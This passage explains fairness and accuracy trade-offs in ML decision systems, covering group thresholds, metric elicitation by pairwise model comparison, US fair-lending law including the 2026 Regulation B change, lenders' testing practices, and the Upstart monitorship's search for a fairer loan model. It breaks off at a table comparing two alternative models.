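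The number of places also matters, though researchers disagree about how. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani suspected that fairness would reduce accuracy more on longer lists, because each place further down the ranking adds less recall and closing a gap takes more swaps. They saw no sign of this at the list sizes they tried in Johnson County. *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (2024), a study of city inspections, derives a relative price of equity that falls as capacity grows. Both views could be right for some capacities, since a service with room for everyone has no trade-off.

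As with COMPAS, improving one fairness metric can worsen another. In the county example, precision was 70% in both groups under a single threshold, but after the re-division it was 71% in group 1 and 65% in group 2.

All the evidence so far that group thresholds cause little loss of accuracy comes from one circle of researchers. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested group thresholds independently in eight evaluations, including lending, health care and education, and got less favourable results. Accuracy fell by about 1 to 16 percentage points. The thresholds narrowed the selection-rate gap in 9 of 14 cases where it started above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of 4 where it started below 0.05.

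Narla used selection rates and equalized odds and did not fix the number of places, so this was not a replication. The thresholds also maximised balanced accuracy, while the reported loss is in ordinary accuracy, so fairness may not account for all of that loss. The five failures among the large gaps each reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or set the thresholds on data the model had not seen in training. The second check supports the four-setting study's practice of dividing places using data from a later period than the training data.

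Group thresholds also require using each person's group in the decision, which some laws restrict. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, therefore tested a single threshold for everyone, with a limit on how many people a service could help. The limit alone determined the threshold in more than 80% of their tests, whatever weight they gave to fairness. When the service could help 25% of people, recall still differed between groups by about 25 percentage points on income data and 32 on COMPAS. A service with one threshold and a fixed number of places to fill selects the people with the highest scores, so it can make its list fairer only by changing the model, which worked poorly for Lamba and colleagues.

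## Finding out which trade-offs people accept

Every method so far requires someone to decide how large a gap is acceptable, but people find it hard to give a number before training starts. A loan manager who doesn't know how narrowing the gap affects errors will probably say zero, or something small like the 0.03 that the invented lender announced. Once she sees that lender's candidates, she could sensibly accept 40 more errors to narrow the selection-rate gap by 0.05, from B to D, but refuse 60 more to narrow it by another 0.01, from D to E. Her limit would then be D's gap of 0.06, which she could hardly have named before seeing the models.

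The number also means little until someone decides what it measures. IBM's *Foundations of trustworthy AI* calls this the biggest challenge in choosing indicators, because each trust dimension has several metrics with different policy consequences. Kush Varshney, who co-wrote the IBM study of four algorithms and wrote the book *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), treats a system's fit with people's values as a goal in its own right. His talk *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming* (2022) lists "value alignment" with explainability and transparency among the attributes of trustworthy AI.

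People find it easier to choose between two actual models than to state a weight as a number, and their choices reveal the weights they use. If the manager prefers D to B, her w, the accuracy she would give up to reduce the gap by one point, is more than 0.4. If she also prefers D to E, it is less than 3. These two answers rule out A, B and E as her best choice.

### Recovering the weights by binary search

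*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a procedure called metric elicitation. Its example is a doctor who has a sense of how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm but has never put a figure on it. The doctor compares pairs of models, and an algorithm works out the figure from as few comparisons as possible.

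For a lender, the procedure describes each model by two shares: TP, the share of all applicants who would repay and get a loan, and TN, the share who would default and are refused. The other two cells of the confusion matrix follow from the base rate. The manager's hidden score for a model is

score = m₁ × TP + m₀ × TN

Only the ratio of m₀ to m₁ matters, since doubling both weights leaves every comparison unchanged.

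Only some pairs of TP and TN are attainable. They form a convex set, because a lender can reach any point on the straight line between two attainable pairs by choosing at random between the corresponding models. For any positive weights m₁ and m₀, the best model lies on the set's upper boundary and approves everyone whose chance of repaying is at least m₀/(m₁ + m₀).

The manager's score rises to a single peak and then falls as the models along this boundary go from lenient to strict. If she prefers the stricter of two models, her favourite must therefore be stricter than the more lenient one, so a binary search can find her favourite.

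### Five questions worked by hand

Suppose another lender has 1,000 applicants whose chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so 500 of them would repay. If it approves everyone whose chance is at least t, it approves 500(1 − t²) good risks and refuses 1,000(t − t²/2) bad ones. Its manager has never said so, but feels that refusing one bad risk is worth as much as approving two good ones.

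| Question | More lenient model: good approved, bad refused | Stricter model: good approved, bad refused | Her choice | Worth of refusing one bad risk, in good approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 457, 250 | 375, 375 | Stricter | Above 0.66 |
| 2 | 375, 375 | 250, 457 | Stricter | Above 1.52 |
| 3 | 320, 420 | 250, 457 | Stricter | Above 1.89 |
| 4 | 250, 457 | 152, 486 | More lenient | 1.89 to 3.38 |
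| 5 | 288, 439 | 250, 457 | More lenient | 1.89 to 2.11 |

In question 2, the stricter model refuses 82 more bad risks but approves 125 fewer good ones. Choosing it makes sense only if refusing one bad risk is worth more than approving 1.52 good ones (125/82). After five answers, the lender knows that its approval threshold should be between 65% and 68%. The best threshold under the manager's true weights is 67%.

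The published procedure uses more questions. It expresses the two weights as an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, picks five evenly spaced angles, and finds the best model for each. The manager then answers four questions, each comparing two neighbouring models, and the algorithm keeps the half of the interval that contains her favourite. Some of these questions would be redundant if her answers were always consistent, but the algorithm must also handle contradictory answers. Reaching a tolerance of 0.02 radians, about one degree, takes seven rounds, or 28 questions. Halving the tolerance adds one round. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this logarithmic growth in the number of questions.

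### What the search assumes

The proof assumes that there are applicants at every level of risk, with no large cluster at exactly the same level, and that the manager cares only about the confusion matrix. The procedure therefore cannot represent the preferences of someone who would give up accuracy for a simpler or more explainable model.

Her answers may be wrong when two models are nearly equal in her eyes, and the search soon reaches such pairs. In question 5, the models score 1,166 and 1,164 on her own scale, a difference worth two good loans in 1,000 applications. If ε is the tolerance and e is the largest difference in score that she might misjudge, the error in the recovered weights is at most

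√2 × ε + (2/k₀) × √(2k₁e)

where k₀ and k₁ depend on how many applicants are near the best threshold. Because of the square root, a manager who judges four times as finely reduces the second part of the error only by half. A mistake on question 5 would hardly matter to this lender, since she finds the two models almost equally good. It could matter more if the lender reused the weights on a different population.

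In a test on artificial data, Hiranandani and colleagues recovered eight pairs of weights to within 0.01. Their procedure was less accurate for ratio metrics such as the F-measure, which combines precision and recall. For one ratio metric on a dataset of 19,020 records, the true weights in the numerator were 0.80 and 0.20, but the procedure returned 0.23 and 0.77. The recovered metric could still rank the better models tolerably well, because it was roughly proportional to the true metric over those models, but such weights are not a reliable guide to what the person values.

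### Adding fairness to the questions

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended the method to gaps between groups. With two groups and two outcomes, the person's hidden cost for a model is

cost = (1 − λ) × (a₁ × FPR + a₂ × FNR) + λ × (b₁ × FPR gap + b₂ × FNR gap)

FPR and FNR are the overall false positive and false negative rates, and the gaps are the absolute differences in those rates between the groups. The a weights represent how bad each kind of error is, the b weights represent how bad each kind of inequality is, and λ represents how much inequality matters compared with error.

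Asking about everything at once would be confusing, and absolute differences also spoil the simple geometry. The researchers therefore split the search into three stages:

- To find the a weights, they show only models that treat both groups identically, so the fairness part of the cost is zero.
- To find the b weights, they give one group a trivial rule, such as approving everybody, and vary the error rates of the other. It is then always clear which group has the higher rate.
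- To find λ, they hold every group but one at the error rates of random guessing and search over a single number.

The number of questions grows quickly with the number of groups and outcomes. At a tolerance of 0.001, the formula gives about 550 questions for two groups and two outcomes, and about 6,000 for three groups and three outcomes, which would take 100 hours at a minute each. The two-group, two-outcome case needs only about 170 questions in practice, or about 60 at a tolerance of 0.1, because the formula includes repeated cycles that only matter with more outcomes.

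The method also requires a manager to compare very poor models. For example, she might have to choose between two models that both approve everyone in group 2. In group 1, one approves 50% of bad risks and refuses 30% of good ones, while the other approves 30% of bad risks and refuses 50% of good ones. The experiments varied error rates only within 0.2 of random guessing, because the method needs rates that are attainable for every group. The invented lender's model B, with false positive rates of 25% and 19%, is well outside that region. The method estimates the manager's preferences among very poor models and assumes that she weighs errors and gaps in the same proportions when the models are good.

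### Simulated answers and real ones

In the main practical test, Hiranandani and colleagues trained 100 classifiers on each of four datasets, including credit card defaults and the Adult census data. They then generated 100 random cost formulas to simulate people's preferences. Ranking the classifiers by the recovered formulas matched the true rankings almost perfectly. Rankings based on common choices, such as equal weights, were less accurate. Estimating only λ and taking the other weights as given also produced less accurate rankings. This is roughly what a team does when it fixes its fairness metric and then asks how much accuracy people would give up for it.

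Both papers tested the procedures on simulated people who follow a formula exactly or almost exactly. The experiments show that the algorithms can recover such a formula if one exists. They don't test whether a loan manager or an applicant has stable weights, understands a confusion matrix, or would give the same answers a week later.

Some people may not have weights of this kind. Someone who accepts any gap up to 0.06 and nothing above it has a limit rather than a weight, but the search would still return a value for λ. Anyone using metric elicitation to set an allowable range should therefore also ask whether there is a gap that no gain in accuracy would justify.

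Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts, or even all of a product's users, could answer in place of one person. A company can show two models to different groups of users and see which group uses the product more. This suits a website better than a lender, because a lender can't measure further use by people it has refused a loan. Heavy use is also weak evidence that a model is fair.

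### Metrics and the values behind them

In comparisons like these, a loss of measured accuracy counts as a loss of something people want. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, argues that this often does not follow. Formally, a set of models has a trade-off when none of the most accurate models meets the fairness or interpretability requirement. But whether the people affected lose anything depends on what the metrics measure, how the model fits into the wider decision process, and what happens over time.

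The COMPAS data record arrests rather than crimes, so a model that is less accurate on them could be a better guide to crime. In lending, accepting a less accurate model now could lead to a more accurate one later, because a lender that approves more people from a group it used to refuse will find out which of them repay.

Varshney's talk gives a mathematical example of how the wider decision process affects the apparent trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It compares a model that gives a human decision-maker only a yes or no with one that gives a graded answer, which stands in for a more interpretable model. The person combines the answer with information the model lacks. Under the talk's assumptions, the pair makes fewer errors with the graded answer, so the trade-off disappears when we measure the accuracy of the person and model together. Varshney acknowledges that the example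 is stylised. The proof assumes that the person's information is independent of the model's once the outcome is fixed, and it treats a truly interpretable model the same as a black box that reports a probability.

Fazelpour says that looking at the whole system often reveals new conflicts between values, and does not claim that the existing ones go away. For a lender, it may therefore be premature to ask a manager, "Would you give up 0.02 of accuracy to shrink the gap by 0.05?" The manager first needs to know which errors make up the 0.02, because forty errors that loan officers would catch are a much smaller loss than forty defaults.

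The choice of metrics can also decide the moral trade-offs before anyone is asked about them. *Valuation Pipelines in AI* (2025), an essay on the Blog of the APA, argues that it does so because each fairness metric carries a practical stance on what fairness is, and that the reasons for the choice are often more or less accidental. If the lender shows its manager only selection-rate gaps, she cannot reveal that she is more concerned about applicants who are refused but would have repaid.

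### Should the allowable range follow the results?

Suppose the lender shows its manager the six candidates and she raises her limit from 0.03 to 0.06. One argument for letting her is that an unattainable limit doesn't help the team choose a model. All six models fail to meet the original limit, so it gives no reason to prefer D to A, even though A's gap is three times as large. The team may also be tempted to meet it with a useless trick like the coin flip. Another argument is that the manager may have chosen 0.03 because she assumed it would require little sacrifice on other measures. If so, learning how much it requires is a good reason to change her mind.

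That reason no longer holds if the candidates misrepresent the trade-off. A range fitted to them would then build the effects of limited data or a narrow search into policy. The error can be large, as it was with the DonorsChoose models, which made the trade-off for equal recall look much larger than it was.

Seeing the candidates can also anchor people's judgement, pulling their later estimates towards the first numbers they saw. After looking at A's gap of 0.18, a manager may find 0.06 modest. Whoever chooses the candidates could exploit this by including a few bad models. Varshney's talk recommends giving people more time to overcome anchoring, but that advice is for people making decisions with an AI's help and may not apply to setting limits. A simple precaution is to write down the limit and the reason for it before training. If the reason was a legal duty or a promise to applicants,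 the candidates' results are not grounds for changing the limit.

The people who bear the gap may have no say in which trade-offs are accepted. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, points out that even the technical rule for choosing the next question determines who gets asked. Who sits on a panel can matter more than how their preferences are elicited. Suppose three managers have a w of 0.2 and two applicants' representatives have a w of 5. In majority votes between pairs of models, B beats every other model, as it would if only the managers voted. If a third representative replaces one of the managers, E wins instead, with less than half of B's gap and 100 more wrong decisions.

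In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its risk management framework, the US standards agency NIST says that people should use their judgement to choose the metrics and set their precise thresholds. Analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but NIST holds that the choice depends on the values at stake, and that organisations should make it openly and be able to justify it. NIST, which is now revising the framework, also wants a broad set of interested parties to inform the decision to deploy. The framework does not specify whose judgement prevails when these parties disagree, or whether they should set the thresholds before or after seeing results.

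A lender can guard against the worst revisions by adopting a floor set by someone else, such as the four-fifths ratio from US employment law. That floor stays fixed whatever the candidates achieve, and the manager can adjust her own stricter target above it. How well the floor protects people depends on how well its metric and number were chosen. Before loosening the target, the lender could require a wider search, with new algorithms, better data, or group thresholds where the law allows them, and an estimate of the smallest attainable gap. It could also test many randomly chosen sets of weights instead of relying on one person's.

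If a serious search still ends at a gap of 0.06 and the reasons for the 0.03 limit still hold, the lender should not deploy any of the models. NIST says everyone involved shares responsibility for asking whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for the purpose. But applications still have to be decided somehow, and if the loan officers who decide them now have a gap of 0.15, rejecting D leaves applicants with that wider gap. The lender therefore needs to measure its officers' decisions with the same metrics before it treats not deploying as the safe choice.

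## How US lenders test models and look for fairer ones

Federal law restricts the fairness limits that lenders in the United States can choose. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids discrimination in all types of credit on grounds including race, sex, age and religion. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids it in housing, including mortgages. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and both affect how a lender can compare candidate models.

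### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender does this if it uses race as an input to its model or deliberately uses a stand-in for race. Separate approval thresholds for each group, which worked well for the public services with limited places, would almost certainly also be disparate treatment.

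Disparate impact does not require intent. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded far more Black than white workers and had little to do with the jobs. A claim has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
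3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet the need as well.

Until July 2026, this test was part of Regulation B, the federal rules that implement ECOA. Under the official commentary, the test was whether a lender could reasonably meet its need "as well by means that are less disparate". That wording appears in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the notice in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test.

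The third step makes comparing candidate models a legal matter. A lender that trains six candidates and deploys one has already built five alternatives to it. If the invented lender deploys model A, with an accuracy of 0.86 and a selection-rate gap of 0.18, a refused applicant can point to model B, with 0.85 and 0.11, as a possible less discriminatory algorithm (LDA). The case would depend on whether B meets the business need "as well" despite making 20 more wrong decisions per 2,000 applicants. The regulation never set a numerical limit on how much worse an alternative could perform, and the online lender Upstart and its outside monitor could not agree on one.

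Model C would be harder to defend, because B is more accurate and has a smaller gap. The lender would have to argue that its business needs C's greater robustness.

### The four-fifths rule

The first step requires a way to decide when a difference is large enough to matter. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring, under which they would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Applying this rule to loans gives an allowable range of 0.8 to 1 for the adverse impact ratio, fixed before anyone trains a model. Model B's ratio of 0.86 is within that range.

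The rule can miss large differences when a lender approves most people. Approval rates of 95% and 77% give a ratio of 0.81, which passes, although the second group's refusal rate is 4.6 times as high. The rule also doesn't account for sample size. If a lender approves four of five applicants from one group and three of five from another, the ratio is 0.75, but one more approval in the second group would raise it to 1. With 10,000 applicants per group, approval rates of 80% and 70% pass with a ratio of 0.875, though the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

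If 80% of one group and 60% of the other would repay, a lender with perfect foresight that approved exactly those applicants would still fail, because the ratio of its approval rates would be 0.75.

The four-fifths rule also doesn't account for what other models could achieve, which is the focus of the third step. A model with a ratio of 0.75 may be lawful if no alternative meets the business need, while one with a ratio of 0.86 may be unlawful if a court finds the disparity substantial and an equally good model would reduce it. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding when to look closer than for deciding which models a lender may deploy.

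### How lenders test their models

Little was known about lenders' testing until recently, partly because regulators' examinations are confidential. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations for *The Fair Lending Model*. They did not interview anyone from smaller lenders or state regulators, and some interviewees may have described their employers too favourably. The study is therefore a better guide to the variety of practices than to how common each one is.

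Everyone interviewed at an institution covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance. These teams usually sort models by risk and give the most thorough testing to those that approve loans or set prices. To prevent disparate treatment, they check each input for a link to a protected characteristic. Some lenders sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Green inputs have a clear connection with credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and model builders may not use red ones.

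Lenders often measure disparate impact with the adverse impact ratio or the standardised mean difference. The standardised mean difference is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If the averages are 640 and 610 and the standard deviation is 100, the result is 0.3. Unlike the adverse impact ratio, it does not depend on where the lender sets its approval threshold.

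Except in mortgage lending, lenders generally do not know applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Many adopted this method after a CFPB paper indicated it was acceptable. But errors in the estimates may make the measured gap between groups wrong, as Taufiq and colleagues found in tests with guessed group membership.

One bank compares each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate, and considers a model low-risk if it does not widen the gap between groups. This is a weak test. In the invented lender's data, 20% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 default. A model that assigned everyone their group's default rate would pass, even though it could not distinguish applicants who will repay from those who will default within either group. The test also does not show whether a fairer model exists.

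### How they search for alternatives

Most of the people interviewed said their firms mainly use drop-one analysis when a model shows a disparity. The firms remove one input, retrain the model, check the disparity and the performance, and repeat with the next input. A model with 50 inputs has about a quadrillion possible input combinations, of which this method covers 50. Removing one input may also achieve little when inputs overlap, because the model can get much the same information from another. Several interviewees said the method no longer works for complex models.

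A few firms train thousands of candidates with different designs and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1 to 2% of the best. The tolerance can decide the result. For the invented lender, a tolerance of 1% below A's accuracy sets the minimum at 0.851, so only A qualifies. A tolerance of 2% lowers the minimum to 0.843, so B also qualifies, and the lender chooses it because its gap is much smaller. B would also qualify if the lender allowed a loss of one percentage point instead of 1%.

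Firms mostly set this tolerance ad hoc, through negotiations between staff responsible for performance and staff responsible for fair lending. Their measures of performance also differ: some use accuracy, some use AUC, and others forecast the loss in dollars. Another common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the cumulative score distributions of people who repay and people who default. One vendor described modellers who would reject an alternative model with a statistic of 0.49 because the original had 0.50.

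Another vendor said modellers often argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC is meaningful. The invented lender's test data contain 1,500 × 500 = 750,000 pairs of one person who repays and one who defaults, so reversing a model's ranking of one pair changes AUC by 0.0000013. The vendor may have been exaggerating, but a loss that small is no reason to reject a fairer model.

Two vendors also complained that lenders tolerate larger performance losses from drift, the gradual decline in a model's performance as conditions change, than from choosing a fairer model. One asked why a lender that lets performance fall by 2.5 or 5% before retraining would reject a similar loss that reduces a disparity. A lender could reply that the losses add up, since a model that starts 1% lower will need retraining sooner. That is a reason to take earlier retraining into account, but it does not justify rejecting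 any loss at all.

Even when the fair lending team finds a good alternative, executives can decide it is not worth the cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. Several interviewees said much of the work is documenting a justification for the regulator. Firms differ widely in how long they search, and there is no agreed rule for when to stop.

### Keeping model builders away from group data

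Many lenders separate the people who build models from those who test them for bias. Only the testers see data on race or sex, to keep those characteristics out of the models. In some firms the builders are not allowed to see the test results either. One engineer said builders would be told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another left a company partly because it would not let builders consider fairness during development.

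In a newer arrangement, the same team finishes building its best-performing model and only then tests it for disparate impact.

The bank that compares predicted default rates with historical ones gives its model builders an automatic bias estimator, which reports disparities without revealing anyone's race or ethnicity. The bank limits how many times they can use it. A lawyer there said that someone who ran 150 versions could remove the disparity by trial and error, which the bank regards as indirect access to data on race and ethnicity. The limit also makes builders less likely to pick a version that looks fair only by luck, but the bank could check for that on new data without restricting the search for a fairer model.

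Lenders take these precautions because they fear that reducing disparate impact will itself count as disparate treatment. Many therefore avoid any training method that uses group data, which rules out most of the methods researchers have developed. Black and colleagues think these lenders read the law too strictly. Some firms compromise by training many models without group data and using that data only to choose among the finished ones. An engineer at one such firm said its lawyers were comfortable with this.

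### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Interviewees said regulators' examinations, more than lawsuits, were the main reason for this work. One lawyer said without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". The interviews took place before the CFPB changed its rules.

The CFPB published the change on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. A neutral practice is unlawful only if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. Under this reading, the invented lender could deploy C even though B is more accurate and has a smaller gap, as long as it did not choose C to disadvantage group 2.

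The CFPB gives three main reasons. First, ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but, in the agency's view, has no wording about effects. The Fair Housing Act, by contrast, makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court relied on that phrase in 2015 when it allowed disparate-impact claims under that Act. Second, fear of liability may lead lenders to consider race when they design policies, or to avoid policies that would expand credit. Third, balancing outcomes by race may violate the Constitution. President Trump had also told agencies, in a 2025 executive order, to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

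Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Opponents pointed out that the 2015 decision also allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on property loans, which doesn't mention effects. The CFPB replied that this section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has no such exemption. Opponents also cited a 1976 report in which a Senate committee told courts to use *Griggs* as a guide to ECOA, but the CFPB gives more weight to the text of the law.

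The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have found that it does, although one of those judgments was later vacated on other grounds. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding the question.

Two lawsuits challenge the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two companies sued in Washington on 27 May. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) reports that one of the companies, BLDS, sells statistical analysis to lenders and others, and that the other, SolasAI, develops software. Both may have a commercial interest in lenders continuing to test. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the change while it considers the case, and written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor,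 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in Boston on 29 October.

### What still applies in December 2026

| Law | Credit covered | Position on disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA | All kinds | Regulation B rules it out, but courts have the final say on what the law means |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other home loans | The Supreme Court's 2015 decision still allows claims |
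| State laws | Varies | Some states allow claims, including New Jersey under a new rule |

A mortgage lender therefore still has a legal reason to look for fairer models, while a credit card company may have one only in certain states. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict anti-discrimination rules. In September, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

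The CFPB also told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). If the people Black and colleagues interviewed were right about what motivates lenders, many lenders will search less for fairer models, even where the law still allows disparate impact claims.

Supporters of the change say it gives lenders clarity, and that lenders already have every incentive to lend to anyone who will repay. The interviews support the complaint that the old system was unclear, since regulators never specified which tests to use or how much performance a lender should give up. But some firms rejected fairer models over tiny losses, and several interviewees said the work would not happen without pressure from regulators, which gives reason to doubt that the profit motive is enough.

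Critics say intent is very hard to prove, especially when a complex model makes the decision. The plaintiffs in the second lawsuit also argue that credit discrimination persists. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the press release announcing the suit, cites evidence that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Unequal denial rates do not by themselves prove intent, so they would be much weaker evidence in court if the CFPB's reading prevails.

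The two sides also disagree about whether looking for a fairer model means making decisions by race. When a lender chooses B over A, every applicant faces the same rule, and the model is not given anyone's race. But the lender chose that rule partly because of its results for each group, and the CFPB objects to pressure on lenders to change policies because of such results. Commenters who opposed the change replied that the agency had given no examples of lenders taking protected characteristics into account to avoid liability. The lenders in the interviews mostly made the opposite mistake, keeping group data from the people who could have used it to build a fairer model.

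Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined to add that confirmation to the regulation, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed and that it had no authority over the other laws involved.

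## Upstart's loan model: how much accuracy may a fairer model give up?

Even while disparate impact was part of the federal credit rules, no regulator said how much accuracy a lender had to give up for a fairer model. One of the few public attempts to settle the question concerned Upstart, whose machine-learning model prices and approves personal loans for partner banks. From 2020 to 2024, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax tested the model as an independent monitor. It found a fairer version that was slightly less accurate, but it and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy it was acceptable to lose.

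### Why Upstart agreed to a monitor

Upstart's model combines ordinary credit records with other facts, such as where an applicant went to university. Upstart says this helps people with short credit histories. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a test of the company's website. It had requested quotes on a $30,000 loan for a 24-year-old New Yorker, changing only the university. Over the life of the loan, a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that the group had collected its quotes over two and a half months, and that changes to the model and the applicant's credit report during that time explained about half of the differences.

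Upstart then stopped grouping universities by their students' admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the incomes for universities where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. Suppose graduates of these universities earn $50,000 on average and graduates of all others earn $60,000. If graduates of one of these universities earn $55,000, that is 10% above their group's average, so the model treats the university like one of the others whose graduates earn $66,000, which is also 10% above average. Relman Colfax tested only the changed model, so it could not measure the effect of these changes.

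The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) sets out the terms of the monitoring. Upstart paid for the work, up to $1.75 million, and agreed to adopt the monitor's recommendations. The Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center promised not to sue while the agreement lasted, unless Upstart broke it by refusing a recommendation. The monitor could not publish Upstart's specific test results, so the public knows roughly how much accuracy the fairer models lost but not how much fairer they were.

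Relman Colfax published four reports, all titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*. The first (April 2021) gives the history of the dispute, the second (November 2021) describes the method, the third (2022) presents the main results, and the fourth (2024) covers the disagreement that ended the work. BLDS, one of the companies now suing over the change to Regulation B, supplied a statistician.

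### When the monitor looked for a fairer model

Upstart's model first predicts how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early, since early repayment costs the investor interest. A pricing program turns these predictions into an interest rate. The applicant then gets an offer if at least one partner bank allows a rate that high.

Relman Colfax measured disparities in approvals with the adverse impact ratio and disparities in interest rates with the standardised mean difference. A ratio below 0.90 or a mean difference above 0.30 triggered a search for a fairer model if the disparity was also statistically significant. These thresholds did not limit which models Upstart could deploy.

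The monitor used 0.90 instead of the four-fifths rule's 0.80 for two reasons. Many financial institutions already used 0.90 in their own tests. Building and testing alternatives is also much easier for an automated model than for a hiring test, so it makes sense to search for them more often.

The approval ratio was below 0.90 only for Black applicants, both in early 2021 and in later tests. Women were also approved less often than men, but the gap was too small to reach the trigger. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but none of these differences exceeded 0.30. Relman Colfax stressed that the disparity for Black applicants was not proof of a violation and that such findings are common in credit models.

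The approval ratio depends partly on the bank's maximum interest rate. A bank with a low maximum refuses more high-risk applicants, so a disparity in predicted risk appears mainly in approvals. If the maximum is high, the bank accepts more of these applicants but charges them higher rates, and the disparity appears mainly in interest rates. The monitor used the rules of a large partner bank with the highest maximum rate, so the approval ratio may have been lower at stricter banks.

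### The search and its conditions

The monitor looked for alternatives to the model that predicts risk, without changing the pricing or approval stages. An optimisation program tried many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs, far more than drop-one analysis covers. For each combination, it tuned the model's settings, retrained the model, and measured its accuracy and disparities. The resulting models never used an applicant's race, but the search used estimates of race to find the fairer ones.

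Relman Colfax would recommend an alternative only if it met these conditions:

- Its accuracy was not meaningfully worse than that of the baseline, the model in use.
- It met the ordinary standards for validating a credit model.
- It created no new significant disparity for another group.
- It did not significantly worsen an existing one.
- It did not predict risk much less accurately for another group.

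The improvement itself had to be statistically significant, but it could be small.

The 0.90 threshold also affects which alternatives pass. In the monitor's example, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against any new harm would reject it, but it can pass under the monitor's conditions because 0.98 is well above 0.90. Those conditions would also allow the ratio for women to fall to 0.91, but would reject an alternative that lowered the ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.91 to 0.89.

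### A range for acceptable accuracy

Much of the third report is about how to define "meaningfully worse" in the first condition. Upstart judges its models by a single error score that covers both default and early repayment. The formula is confidential, but a lower score is better. Like the IBM study, Upstart uses cross-validation. It measures the error on each part, or fold, of its past loans and averages these errors to get the model's score.

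The errors vary because some folds contain loans that are harder to predict. The standard error estimates how uncertain this makes the average:

standard error = s / √k

where s is the standard deviation of the fold errors and k is the number of folds. With five folds, the baseline's standard error was 10 points. Relman Colfax concluded that the average error had a 68% chance of being within 10 points of the reported figure and a 95% chance of being within 20.

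The monitor then argued that by deploying the baseline, Upstart had accepted that the model's error could fall anywhere in this range, so a fairer model whose average error was in the same range would serve the business about as well. The monitor compared this to treating job applicants' test scores as equal if they fall within the same band, a practice US courts have allowed.

The monitor set its limit at 10 points, the narrower range. An alternative model's error is also uncertain, so a model near the edge of the wider range would be more likely to perform worse than the baseline's range allows.

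The limit depends on how many folds the lender uses. Upstart normally uses at least 15, and Relman Colfax calculated that this would reduce the range to about 5 points. It warned that 5 was probably too narrow, because the extra folds come from reshuffling the same loans and are not independent. If Upstart reshuffled until it had 45 folds, the formula would give about 3 points. An alternative that was 4 points worse would then pass with 5 folds and fail with 45, even though the models and the business were the same.

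### The two alternatives

Most models from the search either were too inaccurate even for the 20-point range or did not improve the approval ratios. The monitor focused on two, Model 2 and Model 4, which the table compares with the baseline.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | Better still, with every tested group at 0.90 or above |
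| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
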